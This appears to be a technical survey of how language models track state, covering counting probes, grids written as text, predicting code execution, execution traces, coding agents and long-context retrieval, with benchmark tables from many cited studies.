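The clearest evidence that a network can contain a readable state without using it comes from counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear probe could read the count at every depth they tested. In early layers, the probe's rounded estimate was correct 69% to 96% of the time. Yet changing the value that the probe read at the final token left the answer unchanged.

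When Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last few items with those from another sequence, the model continued from the other sequence's count. The same edit also changed the answer in an object-tracking task. This is evidence that the models carry a state forward along the sequence, and it limits what can be concluded from the boxes task. Tang and colleagues did not find a readable running state at the individual operations, but a failed probe does not rule one out, since early linear probes on Othello failed even though the model represented the board.

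A probe can also do some of the tracking itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) distinguishes decoders that read a single activation from decoders that combine information across several sentences. The second kind could reconstruct a state the model never computed.

### Longer sequences

How a model holds state affects how it fails as a sequence grows. With pairing, one more layer could double the length the model covers, but the models of Li, Guo and Andreas did not reach that limit. They were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply.

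When a model gathers facts at the end, its accuracy depends less on the length of the text than on how many operations concern the question. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box 91% of the time after one operation on it, 74% after two, 67% after six and 57% after seven. Most of this loss came at the second and seventh operations, whereas a step-by-step tracker with a fixed error rate would lose the same proportion at each one. The probes also found a second removal mark, tied to the specific box, which the models did not use. A better method would need this mark, but it faded as operations accumulated.

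Dai and Fan tested 205 models on counting identical items, and every model whose limit they could measure lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. A model typically went from more than 80% exact answers to less than 20% within a narrow range around its limit. The median limit rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the median amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Written reasoning did not raise the median limit, although it helped with tasks whose intermediate values the model can write down and find again. When the items are identical, the model has no landmark for matching a written count to a place in the sequence.

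## Grids and spatial relations written out as text

A table, matrix or game level written as text contains every cell, unlike a chess record, which doesn't show the board. But a model that reads the grid as one line of symbols can lose track of which cells are neighbours. Researchers test this by giving models the same grid in different forms, or the same task on grids of different sizes.

### The arithmetic of row-by-row order

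People usually write a grid as text row by row, with one character per cell and a line break after each row. If the grid is W cells wide, the right-hand neighbour of a cell is 1 character away and the cell below is W + 1 characters away. The vertical distance is therefore 9 characters in a grid 8 cells wide and 301 in a grid 300 cells wide. Adding rows changes neither distance. If people write the grid column by column instead, vertical neighbours are 1 character apart and the distance between horizontal neighbours grows with the grid's height.

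In a grid W characters wide, a transformer could find the cell above by attending W + 1 positions back, but that offset works for only one width. If the entries differ in length, no fixed offset works even within a single grid. In a matrix that contains both 9 and −946, the number of characters between an entry and the one below it depends on the entries in between, so the model has to count entries instead.

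Larger grids bring other difficulties too. The tokeniser may merge several cells into one token, and do so differently from row to row. The task may take more steps that depend on one another, and the answer may contain more cells that must all be right. Any of these could lower accuracy on larger grids, so the most informative experiments hold some of them fixed.

### Game levels as strings

Summerville and Mateas (2016), in *Super Mario as a String*, trained LSTMs to write levels of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* one tile at a time. Their 39 training levels were 16 tiles high and between 200 and 500 tiles wide. They encoded the levels column by column, from the bottom up, because in row order the network would have had to retain at least 200 tiles to relate a tile to the one directly below it. With a marker at the end of each column, the tile to the right came 17 places later. The networks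 learned this period without any rule enforcing it, and every column they generated was exactly 16 tiles high.

Summerville and Mateas tried three changes to this encoding:

- Snaking reads one column upwards and the next downwards. By their count, the two halves of an example pipe were 17 tiles apart in the plain order and 7 in the snaking order.
- Path marks show the route of a simulated player through the level.
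- Depth marks show how far into the level a column lies. During training, the networks looked back only 200 symbols, or about 12 columns.

They generated 4,000 levels with each network and measured how many a simulated player could complete:

| Extra marks | Every column read upwards | Snaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 39% |
| Depth | 51% | 37% |
| Player's path | 96% | 93% |
| Path and depth | 94% | 97% |

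Path marks helped far more than any change in reading order. They probably work because they show where the player is in each column, which the network would otherwise have to infer from earlier columns. Snaking hurt unless the text also had path marks. It brings horizontal neighbours closer near the turn and moves them further apart at the other end of the column, so the average distance stays at 17. The distance also varies with height, whereas in the plain order it is fixed.

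Sudhakaran, González-Duque and colleagues (2023), in *MarioGPT*, kept the column order but started from a small pretrained transformer with 96 million parameters. It read the previous 50 columns as 700 tokens, one per tile, so a horizontal neighbour was 14 tokens away. Longer windows helped little. MarioGPT predicted 93% of the non-empty tiles correctly, against 46% for an LSTM, and a simulated player completed 88.4% of its levels, against about 31% of the LSTM's. These results don't show that attention handles grids better, because the same transformer without pretraining predicted only 31% of the tiles, fewer than the LSTM. Playability is also a lenient test, because a player can complete a level as long as each stretch connects with the next.

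### Matrices as text and as images

Some tasks require every cell of a grid to be exactly right. Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, use the term "serialisation friction" for the difficulty caused by writing a grid as text that keeps every entry but loses the layout. They compared GLM-4-9B, a language model that read grids as text, with Glyph, a GLM model with an added image encoder, which read the same grids as pictures. They fine-tuned both on each task.

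The first task was to transpose a matrix, which turns its rows into columns. The second was to compute one step of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is live or dead and its next state depends on its eight neighbours. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right. The table shows results for models trained and tested on a single grid size. The errors per cell are calculated from the text scores, assuming that errors are independent.

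| Task | Grid | Text: whole answer right | Text: implied errors per cell | Image: whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | 12 × 12 | 92.7% | 0.05% | over 90% |
| Transpose | 20 × 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| Game of Life | 4 × 4 | 86.5% | 0.9% | over 99.7% |
| Game of Life | 8 × 8 | 46.6% | 1.2% | over 99.7% |

The text model's scores on matrix transposition and the Game of Life fell for different reasons. If its error rate per cell had stayed at the 12 × 12 level, it would have transposed about 81% of the 20 × 20 matrices correctly, far more than it did, so each entry became much harder to place as the matrix grew. In the Game of Life, a constant error rate would have lowered the score from 86.5% to 56%, so most of the fall to 46.6% comes from having four times as many cells to get right. The text model did worse than the image model on every Game of Life grid, but growing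 distance explains little of its decline.

The text model did not learn a general method for transposing matrices from training on a mixture of sizes. After training on 12 × 12, 14 × 14 and 16 × 16 matrices, it correctly transposed 57.4% of the 16 × 16 matrices, 4.1% of the 18 × 18 ones and none of the 20 × 20 ones. The image model scored 95.4% at 16 × 16 but also had trouble with the larger sizes.

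The third task was LU decomposition, which splits a matrix into a lower and an upper triangular matrix whose product is the original. Each step uses the results of the previous ones. Models trained on 3 × 3 matrices were almost perfect at that size with either input, but at 4 × 4 the text model scored 15.3% and the image model 88.4%. When Lo and colleagues trained on a mixture of sizes, the text model scored below 1% even at 3 × 3, down from 99.8% in the single-size run. That looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the text format. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, so a model that rarely produced one had little to learn from.

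To test whether images helped only because of the image encoder, Lo and colleagues also rendered the serialised text as a picture, with its numbers and brackets wrapped across lines so that the columns no longer lined up. At every matrix size, this version did worse than plain text, while a picture of the matrix in its proper layout did best. The layout therefore mattered, not just the image encoder. They caution that the text and image models still differed in their pretraining and in how they divided the input into units.

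Images are not a general solution, however. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models, without fine-tuning them, to convert a picture of a coloured grid into the matching matrix of numbers. With three colours, GPT-5-mini got 97.3% of 6 × 6 grids completely right but none at 9 × 9. Gemini 3 Flash got 97.3% right at 9 × 9, 69.7% at 12 × 12 and none at 20 × 20.

Probes on the image encoders of two open models with 8 billion parameters recovered every cell of a 32 × 32 grid, although the full models failed to transcribe grids as small as 9 × 9. Their errors generally increased from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they wrote the answer. Even with an image as input, a model has to write its output as a sequence and keep track of its place.

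### The same table in two orders

Comparing text with images changes many things at once, but Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) kept everything as text and changed only the order in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*. They wrote out each table twice, once row by row with the column names listed at the top, and once column by column with each name directly before its values. Each table had 256 cells, in one of five shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. The question identified a row by its value in one column and asked for its value in another. They tested three models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters each.

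| Shape | Better order | Lead over the other order, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 64 rows × 4 columns | Row by row | 42 to 54 |
| 4 rows × 64 columns | Column by column | 35 to 59 |

The cells and the question were identical in each pair, so the table cannot explain the gap. When one model answered wrongly on the wide tables written row by row, it named a value from the correct row in 69% of cases but from the correct column in only 4%. On the tall tables written column by column, its wrong answers came from the correct column in 77% of cases and the correct row in 7%. Writing row by row keeps each row together in the text, but finding a column then requires matching positions across rows, and writing column by column does the reverse.

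The position of column names affected accuracy, as did the distance between cells. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues wrote tables column by column. Averaged over 16 table shapes, accuracy was 36% when each name stood beside its column, so that the model did not have to count columns, and 6% when all the names were listed at the top.

They also tested lists that were not tables. Each record named a group and gave a value, and the model had to find the one value that two groups shared. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's records were listed together and 11% when the groups alternated. Every version contained the same tokens, so the tokeniser did not cause the difference. They ran this test on only one model, and even its best score was low.

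### Tokens and cells in larger grids

*Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested released models on much larger text grids, without fine-tuning. The five tasks were to say which quarter of a grid contained an X, give the coordinates of the X after reflecting it across the middle, find the letters nearest to and farthest from an X, find a hidden word, and slide an X until it hit a wall. The table compares average accuracy on the five smallest and five largest grids for GPT-4.1 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 16,000 reasoning tokens.

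| Task | Range of grid sizes | GPT-4.1: smallest | GPT-4.1: largest | Claude 3.7: smallest | Claude 3.7: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 2 × 2 to 300 × 300 | 86% | 35% | 98% | 58% |
| Reflection | 2 × 2 to 200 × 200 | 14% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Nearest and farthest | 10 × 10 to 200 × 200 | 76% | 8% | 100% | 16% |
| Three-letter word | 5 × 5 to 100 × 100 | 72.5% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| One slide | 5 × 5 to 75 × 75 | 64% | 16% | 88% | 20% |

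Random guessing would give 25% on the first task. The models failed even though the largest prompts, at about 90,000 tokens, fit within every model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can accept. Each setting had only ten trials, so small differences between models mean little.

In the first task, the models usually named the right quarter for the place where they thought the X was, so most errors came from misreading its position. Reasoning tokens did not prevent these errors. On the task's largest grids, Claude scored 58% with reasoning and 61% without it.

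Bai and colleagues then changed the characters while keeping the layout. In the standard format, the tokeniser of the OpenAI models turned each dot and the space after it into one token, so a row of 300 cells took about 300 tokens. Without the spaces, it merged up to 32 dots into a single token, and accuracy on the first task improved significantly. The model had fewer tokens to count, and the X stood out more. Removing the spaces from the word search made the tokeniser merge neighbouring letters into arbitrary chunks that often cut across the hidden word, and accuracy fell more steeply than before.

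Removing the spaces shortened the distance between rows in both tasks, so distance alone cannot explain why performance improved on one and got worse on the other. A format suits a task if its tokens match the units the task needs.

Distance still seems to matter within the word search. The models found left-to-right words most often, then backwards words, and words running up a column least often. In a grid 100 cells wide, the first and last letters of a nine-letter word are 8 tokens apart in a row and about 800 apart in a column. But left-to-right words are far more common in training text than vertical ones, so familiarity could also explain the ranking.

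### Grids that change step by step

Finding a cell in a fixed grid may take one step, but following a series of moves requires each step to build on the last. In *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), Yamada, Bao and colleagues asked GPT-4 what it would find after walking through a small map. In a statistical model fitted to 6,100 answers, each additional move multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.71, while the number of connections in the map had no significant effect. They also described the same 3 × 3 grid row by row, in snaking order, and in random order with coordinates. GPT-4 did best with the row-by-row description, even though coordinates state every position explicitly.

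A written grid can also reduce the number of reasoning steps a model needs. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) gave models stories that stated the relative positions of pairs of objects, such as one being to the left of another. A language model extracted these relations, and a program combined them into a text grid, so the model answering the question only had to read off the result. Using the grid instead of the story improved performance by up to 42% on questions that combined as many as ten relations, but by only 5% on descriptions written by people.

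*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long chains of changes to a grid. Each problem gave a starting grid of 252 or 256 cells, the rules for one type of operation and a list of up to 64 events. The model had to return the final grid with every value correct. The eight types of operation included painting an area, reflecting a box, growing a connected region and sliding objects until something blocked them. The models could write up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, but had no tools.

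The prompts listed each non-empty cell with its coordinates instead of drawing the grid. A model could therefore find a cell by its name without counting W + 1 characters, so row width hardly mattered. The models also had little trouble reading and writing the grid. When there were no events, every model returned the starting grid correctly at least 188 times out of 192. The table gives the share of completely correct grids after different numbers of events. The bottom row shows what GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored if its success rate on single events had applied independently to each event.

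| Model | 1 event | 8 events | 16 events | 32 events | 64 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 76% | 45% | 30% | 13% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 71% | 47% | 32% | 18% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 17% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 3% | under 1% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 9% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if errors were independent | 95% | 68% | 46% | 22% | 4–5% |

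At 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got almost three times as many grids right as the independent-error formula from the first section predicts. The formula uses one average success rate, but some operations were much easier than others. For example, if the success rate per event were 99% on half of the problems and 91% on the other half, the average would be 95%, but 26% of the problems would still be right after 64 events. The model's 25 correct grids at 64 events fit such a mixture. Sixteen came from recolouring connected regions and eight from an operation that pushes values to one side and merges equal neighbours. On painting, the model got 22 of 24 grids right after eight events and none after 64.

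Recolouring may be easier because it gives a whole region one new value and so erases earlier mistakes there. Sequences of the pushing operation contained fewer difficult steps, since half of their 64 events set a single cell. Early events still mattered in nearly all problems. When Xu and colleagues ran a program that made all the single-cell changes but skipped the main operations in the first half of the list, it reached the correct final grid in only 3 of 192 cases.

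Counting events also underestimates the number of steps. In one operation, each event replaces a group of connected cells with values calculated from their neighbours. In the standard two-dimensional version, an average event required reading about 59 cell values, so the 52 such events in a sequence of 64 required roughly 3,000 readings. A model that made independent errors on one in a thousand readings would finish without a mistake less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the eight problems. With smaller groups, which halved the number of readings, it solved five of eight.

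GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on two- and four-dimensional grids after one event, but after 16 events it solved 49 of 64 problems in two dimensions and 17 of 64 in four. The grids had the same number of cells, but each cell in the four-dimensional grid had more neighbours to check and a longer coordinate to copy.

Many wrong answers were close to correct. When GPT-5.6 Sol made a mistake after 16 events, it typically had 4 of about 256 cells wrong. When it made a mistake after 64 events, it typically had 33 wrong, as one would expect if later events spread earlier errors. Claude 5 Sonnet more often failed to answer. After 64 events, 134 of its 192 responses were empty or did not contain a valid grid, perhaps because some reached the token limit.

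### Larger models

Larger models did better on grids, although they also lost accuracy as grids and sequences grew. In Yamada and colleagues' test, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters got almost nothing right after eight moves, while the 70-billion-parameter model did reasonably well on some maps. In Zhang and colleagues' transcription test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was much more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one. Lo and colleagues repeated the transposition task with a 3-billion-parameter text model. Its accuracy fell from 97.3% at 4 × 4 to zero at 8 × 8, while the 9-billion-parameter model had handled 12 × 12 matrices. Those two models also differed in design and training data, so parameter count may not explain the whole gap.

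GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on Grid-Bench than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, although OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models. It solved more problems after 16 events than GPT-5.4 Mini did after one. Xu and colleagues ran these tests in September 2026 and did not include the newer GPT-6 Sol.

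## Following variables and files through code

A program's text gives its instructions but usually not the values its variables take as it runs. Working out those values from the text is a form of state tracking, and researchers can check the answer exactly by running the program. The lines that determine a value may be far apart. The meaning of a name depends on the latest assignment that ran and the function it ran in. In a large project, it also depends on which file defines the name and how later edits have changed that file.

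A ten-line Python program shows the problem:

```
rate = 3
def charge(n):
    return n * rate
def reset():
    rate = 10
reset()
total = 0
for n in [2, 5, 4]:
    total = total + charge(n)
print(total)
```

The program prints 33, which is 3 × (2 + 5 + 4). The loop uses the value of `rate` from line 1, even though line 5 also assigns a value to `rate` and runs before the loop. Python treats a name assigned inside a function as local to that function, so `reset` creates a second `rate` and discards it when it finishes. A model that used the latest assignment to `rate` would answer 110. Changing line 1 to `rate = 4` changes the output to 44, but changing the number on line 5 has no effect. The same would be true if hundreds of lines of unrelated functions stood between line 1 and the loop.

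### How many steps affect the output

CRUXEval, a widely used benchmark, contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the correct output. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measured the sensitivity of these functions by tracing each function's execution on its input, writing out every pass through a loop as separate steps, and counting the steps at which changing a variable's value could change the output. The functions formed two clusters, one in which nearly every step mattered and one in which very few did, with the rest spread between them.

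A model can answer correctly on the low-sensitivity functions by finding the few relevant lines, but on the others it has to follow nearly every step. An average score on such a benchmark mixes these two abilities, so a model that relies on a few relevant lines could still score fairly well.

The researchers conclude that understanding real code requires the harder levels of state tracking, in which variables are updated from their own values or swapped. The measurement only partly supports this, because the theorem that links sensitivity to these levels is about how sensitivity grows with length, and CRUXEval's functions are short. A five-line function that uses each line once has the highest possible sensitivity even if no variable is updated from its own value.

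### Longer runs of the same program

CRUXEval's short functions also no longer separate strong models well. Meta's Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, predicted 94.3% of the outputs correctly, according to *CWM* (2025).

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) is a harder test that uses 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. Models without tools had to give each program's output for two inputs, one that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ended. The table shows the share of correct answers among completed responses.

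| Model | Reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
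| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

Written reasoning made the largest difference. Among the models that used it, the gap between the strongest and the weakest grew with run length. Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion parameters) trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 points on the shorter runs and by 33 on the longer ones. The models also differ in ways other than size, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to size.

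The output of a long run isn't always hard to predict. One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates three variables for each character. Its shorter input has 5 characters, and its longer input has 1,002, which alternate between 0 and 1. On the longer input, the program adds 2 to its total at every even step and i − 1 at every odd step i. The total is therefore (0 + 2 + … + 1,000) + 501 × 2 = 251,502, which a model can calculate from the pattern without simulating each step.

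Such shortcuts probably explain why the number of steps only weakly predicted errors. Among Python programs, after adjusting for the model, the type of task and the amount of data in memory, each doubling of the run's length raised the odds of an error by about 5%, and the margin of error included no effect. Longer inputs still clearly reduced accuracy. In 2,397 comparisons with identical Python code, switching from the shorter to the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. The longer inputs also changed the values, the branches taken and the length of the answer, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of run length alone.

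One routine, taken from the real software library NetworkX, solves an optimisation problem on a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) instead counted the decisions, such as if-tests, that a program makes on the way to its output. The accuracy of 14 models dropped sharply as the number of decisions rose to three. It then partly recovered but generally stayed lower on paths with more decisions. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, and its accuracy did not decline.

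### Chains of assignments

Artificial programs leave models fewer shortcuts. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 steps, each of which combined two earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The models could write out their work. Average accuracy across 15 open models fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

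Larger models did not avoid the decline. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and the largest, Kimi K2.5, lost more than 55 percentage points of accuracy between the shortest and longest lists. So did gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Some of the errors come from difficult arithmetic, since repeated multiplication can produce very large numbers, but accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% on problems in which every value stayed below 100.

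Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step could reach for its values. When a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier, accuracy was 24 points lower on average than when it could use only the latest result and one of the starting numbers. The models did worse with the longer reach even though a smaller share of the steps mattered, since about one result in eight went unused by any later step. This suggests that finding the right earlier value is a separate difficulty.

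Ten of the models usually showed their steps, so the researchers could check each step. On lists of 95 steps, these models made their first mistake after about 27 steps on average. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake. Skipped steps and wrong or swapped values rose from 22.5% of first mistakes on the shortest lists to 36.3% on the longest. Some of the decline came from responses with no readable answer, which made up 43% of the wrong responses at 95 steps.

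*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar mistakes in programs of 30 instructions. Models skipped updates, stopped partway through, and kept using a variable's old value after the program had reset it to zero.

### Writing the state out

An execution trace lists the lines that a program runs, in order, with the values of its variables after each one. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, collected traces from about 300,000 Python functions and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested it on CRUXEval:

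| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.8% |
| Trained to give the output directly | 49.3% |
| Trained to write all variables after every line | 78.7% |
| Trained to write only the variables that changed | 79.7% |
| Trained to update a single current state | 73.3% |

The last version is given only the program and the current values. It predicts the values after the next line, which then replace the old ones. It got 96.3% of single predictions completely right and needed 8.3 predictions per function on average. If errors were independent, the formula from the first section would give 0.963^8.3, or 73%, which almost exactly matches the observed score.

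On short functions, the version that updates a single state did worse than the two that keep the whole trace, partly because it had to count through strings from the beginning at each step. It did better on long runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested a program that simulates a small binary counter on nine inputs. The single-state version got eight right, and the versions that keep the trace got four and five. On the largest input, the single-state version made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. A model would need to be about 99.995% accurate per step to have an even chance of this, so its errors on CRUXEval must come mostly from particular operations that the counter does not use, such as finding a position in a string. The test was small, but it shows the benefit of discarding old states, which keeps the text that the model reads the same length however long the program runs.

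Meta's Code World Model learned to write traces from more than 120 million functions. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where those traces go wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, the model got 85.0% of CRUXEval right. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the failures. In a controlled test with five nested functions, the model was always right on non-string data, such as numbers and lists, but only 25% of the time on strings. Rahmani attributes this to how the tokeniser splits strings. For example, the separator "-." is one token by itself, but that token does not appear when the tokeniser splits "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find the separator.

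Rahmani also gave the model programs that rearrange the values of five variables up to 128 times, with a full list of values after each rearrangement. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements, and GPT-5 declined too. The model usually computed the new values correctly but then wrote the wrong next line of the program. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at every step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, which implies an error rate below 0.1% per update. The model could keep track of the values but lost its place among nearly identical lines, much as the models in Dai and Fan's test lost count of identical items.

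### What training on traces and code changes

Getting better at predicting what code does could help a model write or repair code. Meta tested this with four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, adding one kind of data at a time. In one of the tests, SWE-bench Verified, a model uses tools to fix real bugs in software projects.

| Additional training data | CRUXEval outputs | SWE-bench Verified |
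|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and recorded agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Traces raised output-prediction scores by 29 points but did not improve bug fixing. Recorded sessions of agents working in real projects raised bug-fixing scores by almost four points and output-prediction scores by less than one.

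Other studies also found limited transfer. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed traces into general code training, their best version raised scores for writing short functions from 56.7% to 58.5%, and some other versions lowered them. In *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025), fine-tuning without traces raised a Gemma 2 model's output prediction score from 41.5% to 57.5%, while fine-tuning with traces raised it to 57.2% or 58.2%, depending on the kind of trace. The format probably matters, since traces helped Llama 3.1 8B most when the model wrote them out before answering.

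Traces seem to help models find errors in longer programs. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on whether a program could violate a stated property. Without training on traces, the model caught 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. After training on traces of bugs, and with written reasoning, it caught 91.7% and 57.1%. The gain was larger for the longer programs, though the model still caught a smaller share of their violations.

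Training on ordinary code may also help a model track state in plain English. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared models with versions of the same models that had extra training on code, using a task that involves tracking the contents of seven boxes. Boxes that change need to be scored separately from boxes that don't, because a model can answer correctly about an unchanged box by copying its initial contents. The original Llama with 7 billion parameters was right 98% of the time when no operation had affected the box and 4% of the time otherwise.

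Code training improved Llama 2 only slightly at 7 billion parameters but clearly at 13 and 70 billion. It also clearly improved DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, perhaps because that model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of extra code, compared with 500 billion for Code Llama. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right. Extra training on mathematics had little effect.

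The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training on code, because the second model in each pair also had more training overall. Tang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, tracked boxes through several operations much more reliably than CodeLlama-13B, a smaller model trained on code.

### Whole repositories

A repository contains all the files in a software project and can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on inputs from 32,000 to one million tokens. One task asks multiple-choice questions about a whole repository. The other gives the model a bug report and a set of files and asks for a fix that passes the project's tests. On the bug-fixing task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 29% at 32,000 tokens to 3% at 256,000.

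The prompt always included the files that the real fix had changed, and the researchers added random files from the same project to reach the target length. Longer prompts therefore contained more irrelevant text rather than a longer chain of changes. But the set of bugs differed at each length, so some of the decline may come from harder projects.

On the multiple-choice task, *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models lose much of their accuracy beyond a certain length, while others lose less, and that the pattern differs between model families. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find and combine facts in a fixed set of files. LEAPS also includes the separate task of following a series of edits to the files, which the next section covers.

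### Agents that run the code

Coding agents complete long programming tasks despite these weaknesses because they do not have to track the state internally. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its commands. Meta's training sessions used a typical set of actions: create a file, edit a file, run a command, and view a file. To find the value of a variable after 1,002 steps, an agent can run the program and read the result. To see a function after twenty edits, it can open the file, which contains only the current version. The interpreter and the disk store the exact state, and a recent printout puts the relevant facts close to the point where the model needs them.

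Running code also lets an agent notice its mistakes. Meta's Code World Model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per bug. When it wrote 16 candidate fixes and a set of new tests, ran the tests and submitted the best candidate, it solved 65.8%. The tools and the program that managed the model's work had a comparable effect, with scores ranging from 36.0% to 53.9% depending on the setup.

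A model's score on predicting a program's output without tools therefore cannot show how well an agent will do, and an agent's score cannot show how well its model follows a program unaided. Even with tools, some of the difficulty remains. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) notes that agents spend much of their effort finding the relevant code in a repository, and that irrelevant text in their input lowers their accuracy.

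Running a program also shows what the code does, which may differ from what it should do. *DuET* (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, predict the correct answers to test cases from a description of the problem. The model could write a program and run it, or write a pseudocode outline and work through it step by step. For programs that ran for up to about 100 steps, working through the outline was often more accurate, because it avoided bugs in the generated code. Combining the two methods gave the best results.

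## Long documents: finding a fact and computing a state

Suppose a hotel logs every arrival, payment and room change for a year. One line of the log shows what a particular guest paid on 3 May. To count the guests who paid in cash, a reader has to check every line. If several guests have swapped rooms, no line states who is in room 12 now, so the reader has to work through the changes. Benchmarks for long inputs test finding a fact, combining facts and computing a state separately. The strongest models almost always find a stated fact, even among hundreds of thousands of tokens, but they become less accurate as the input gets longer when they have to combine many facts or compute a state.

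### Finding a stated fact

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, in which a researcher inserts a sentence into a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used more confusing surrounding text. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens each. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others came from a search for text related to the question. Models did best when the answer passage was at the beginning or end of the list and worst when it was in the middle.

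OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo varied in accuracy by more than 20 percentage points depending on the position of the right passage. It answered 88.3% of questions correctly when it saw only that passage and 56.1% when it saw no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy for the worst positions fell below 56.1%, so it would have done better with no passages. The passages came to at most about 3,000 tokens. A version of the model that accepted four times as much text did no better on inputs short enough for both.

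Liu and colleagues also tested lists of up to 300 random keys and values, asking for the value of one key. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but several other models missed keys in the middle of the list. Putting the question both before and after the list made retrieval nearly perfect, probably because each token in the list could then attend to the question. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, where related text can be mistaken for the answer.

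The preference for the two ends comes at least partly from training. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 353 million parameters and gave them a list of 500 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The attention heads showed no trend towards recent tokens before training, but afterwards most favoured recent tokens, the earliest tokens, the neighbours of a matching token, or some combination of these.

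Different training data can reduce the loss of accuracy in the middle of long texts. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) largely removed it by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short segments of about 128 tokens, anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In *Context Rot* (July 2025), a report from the retrieval company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber found no notable effect of position in an ordinary needle test with 11 positions.

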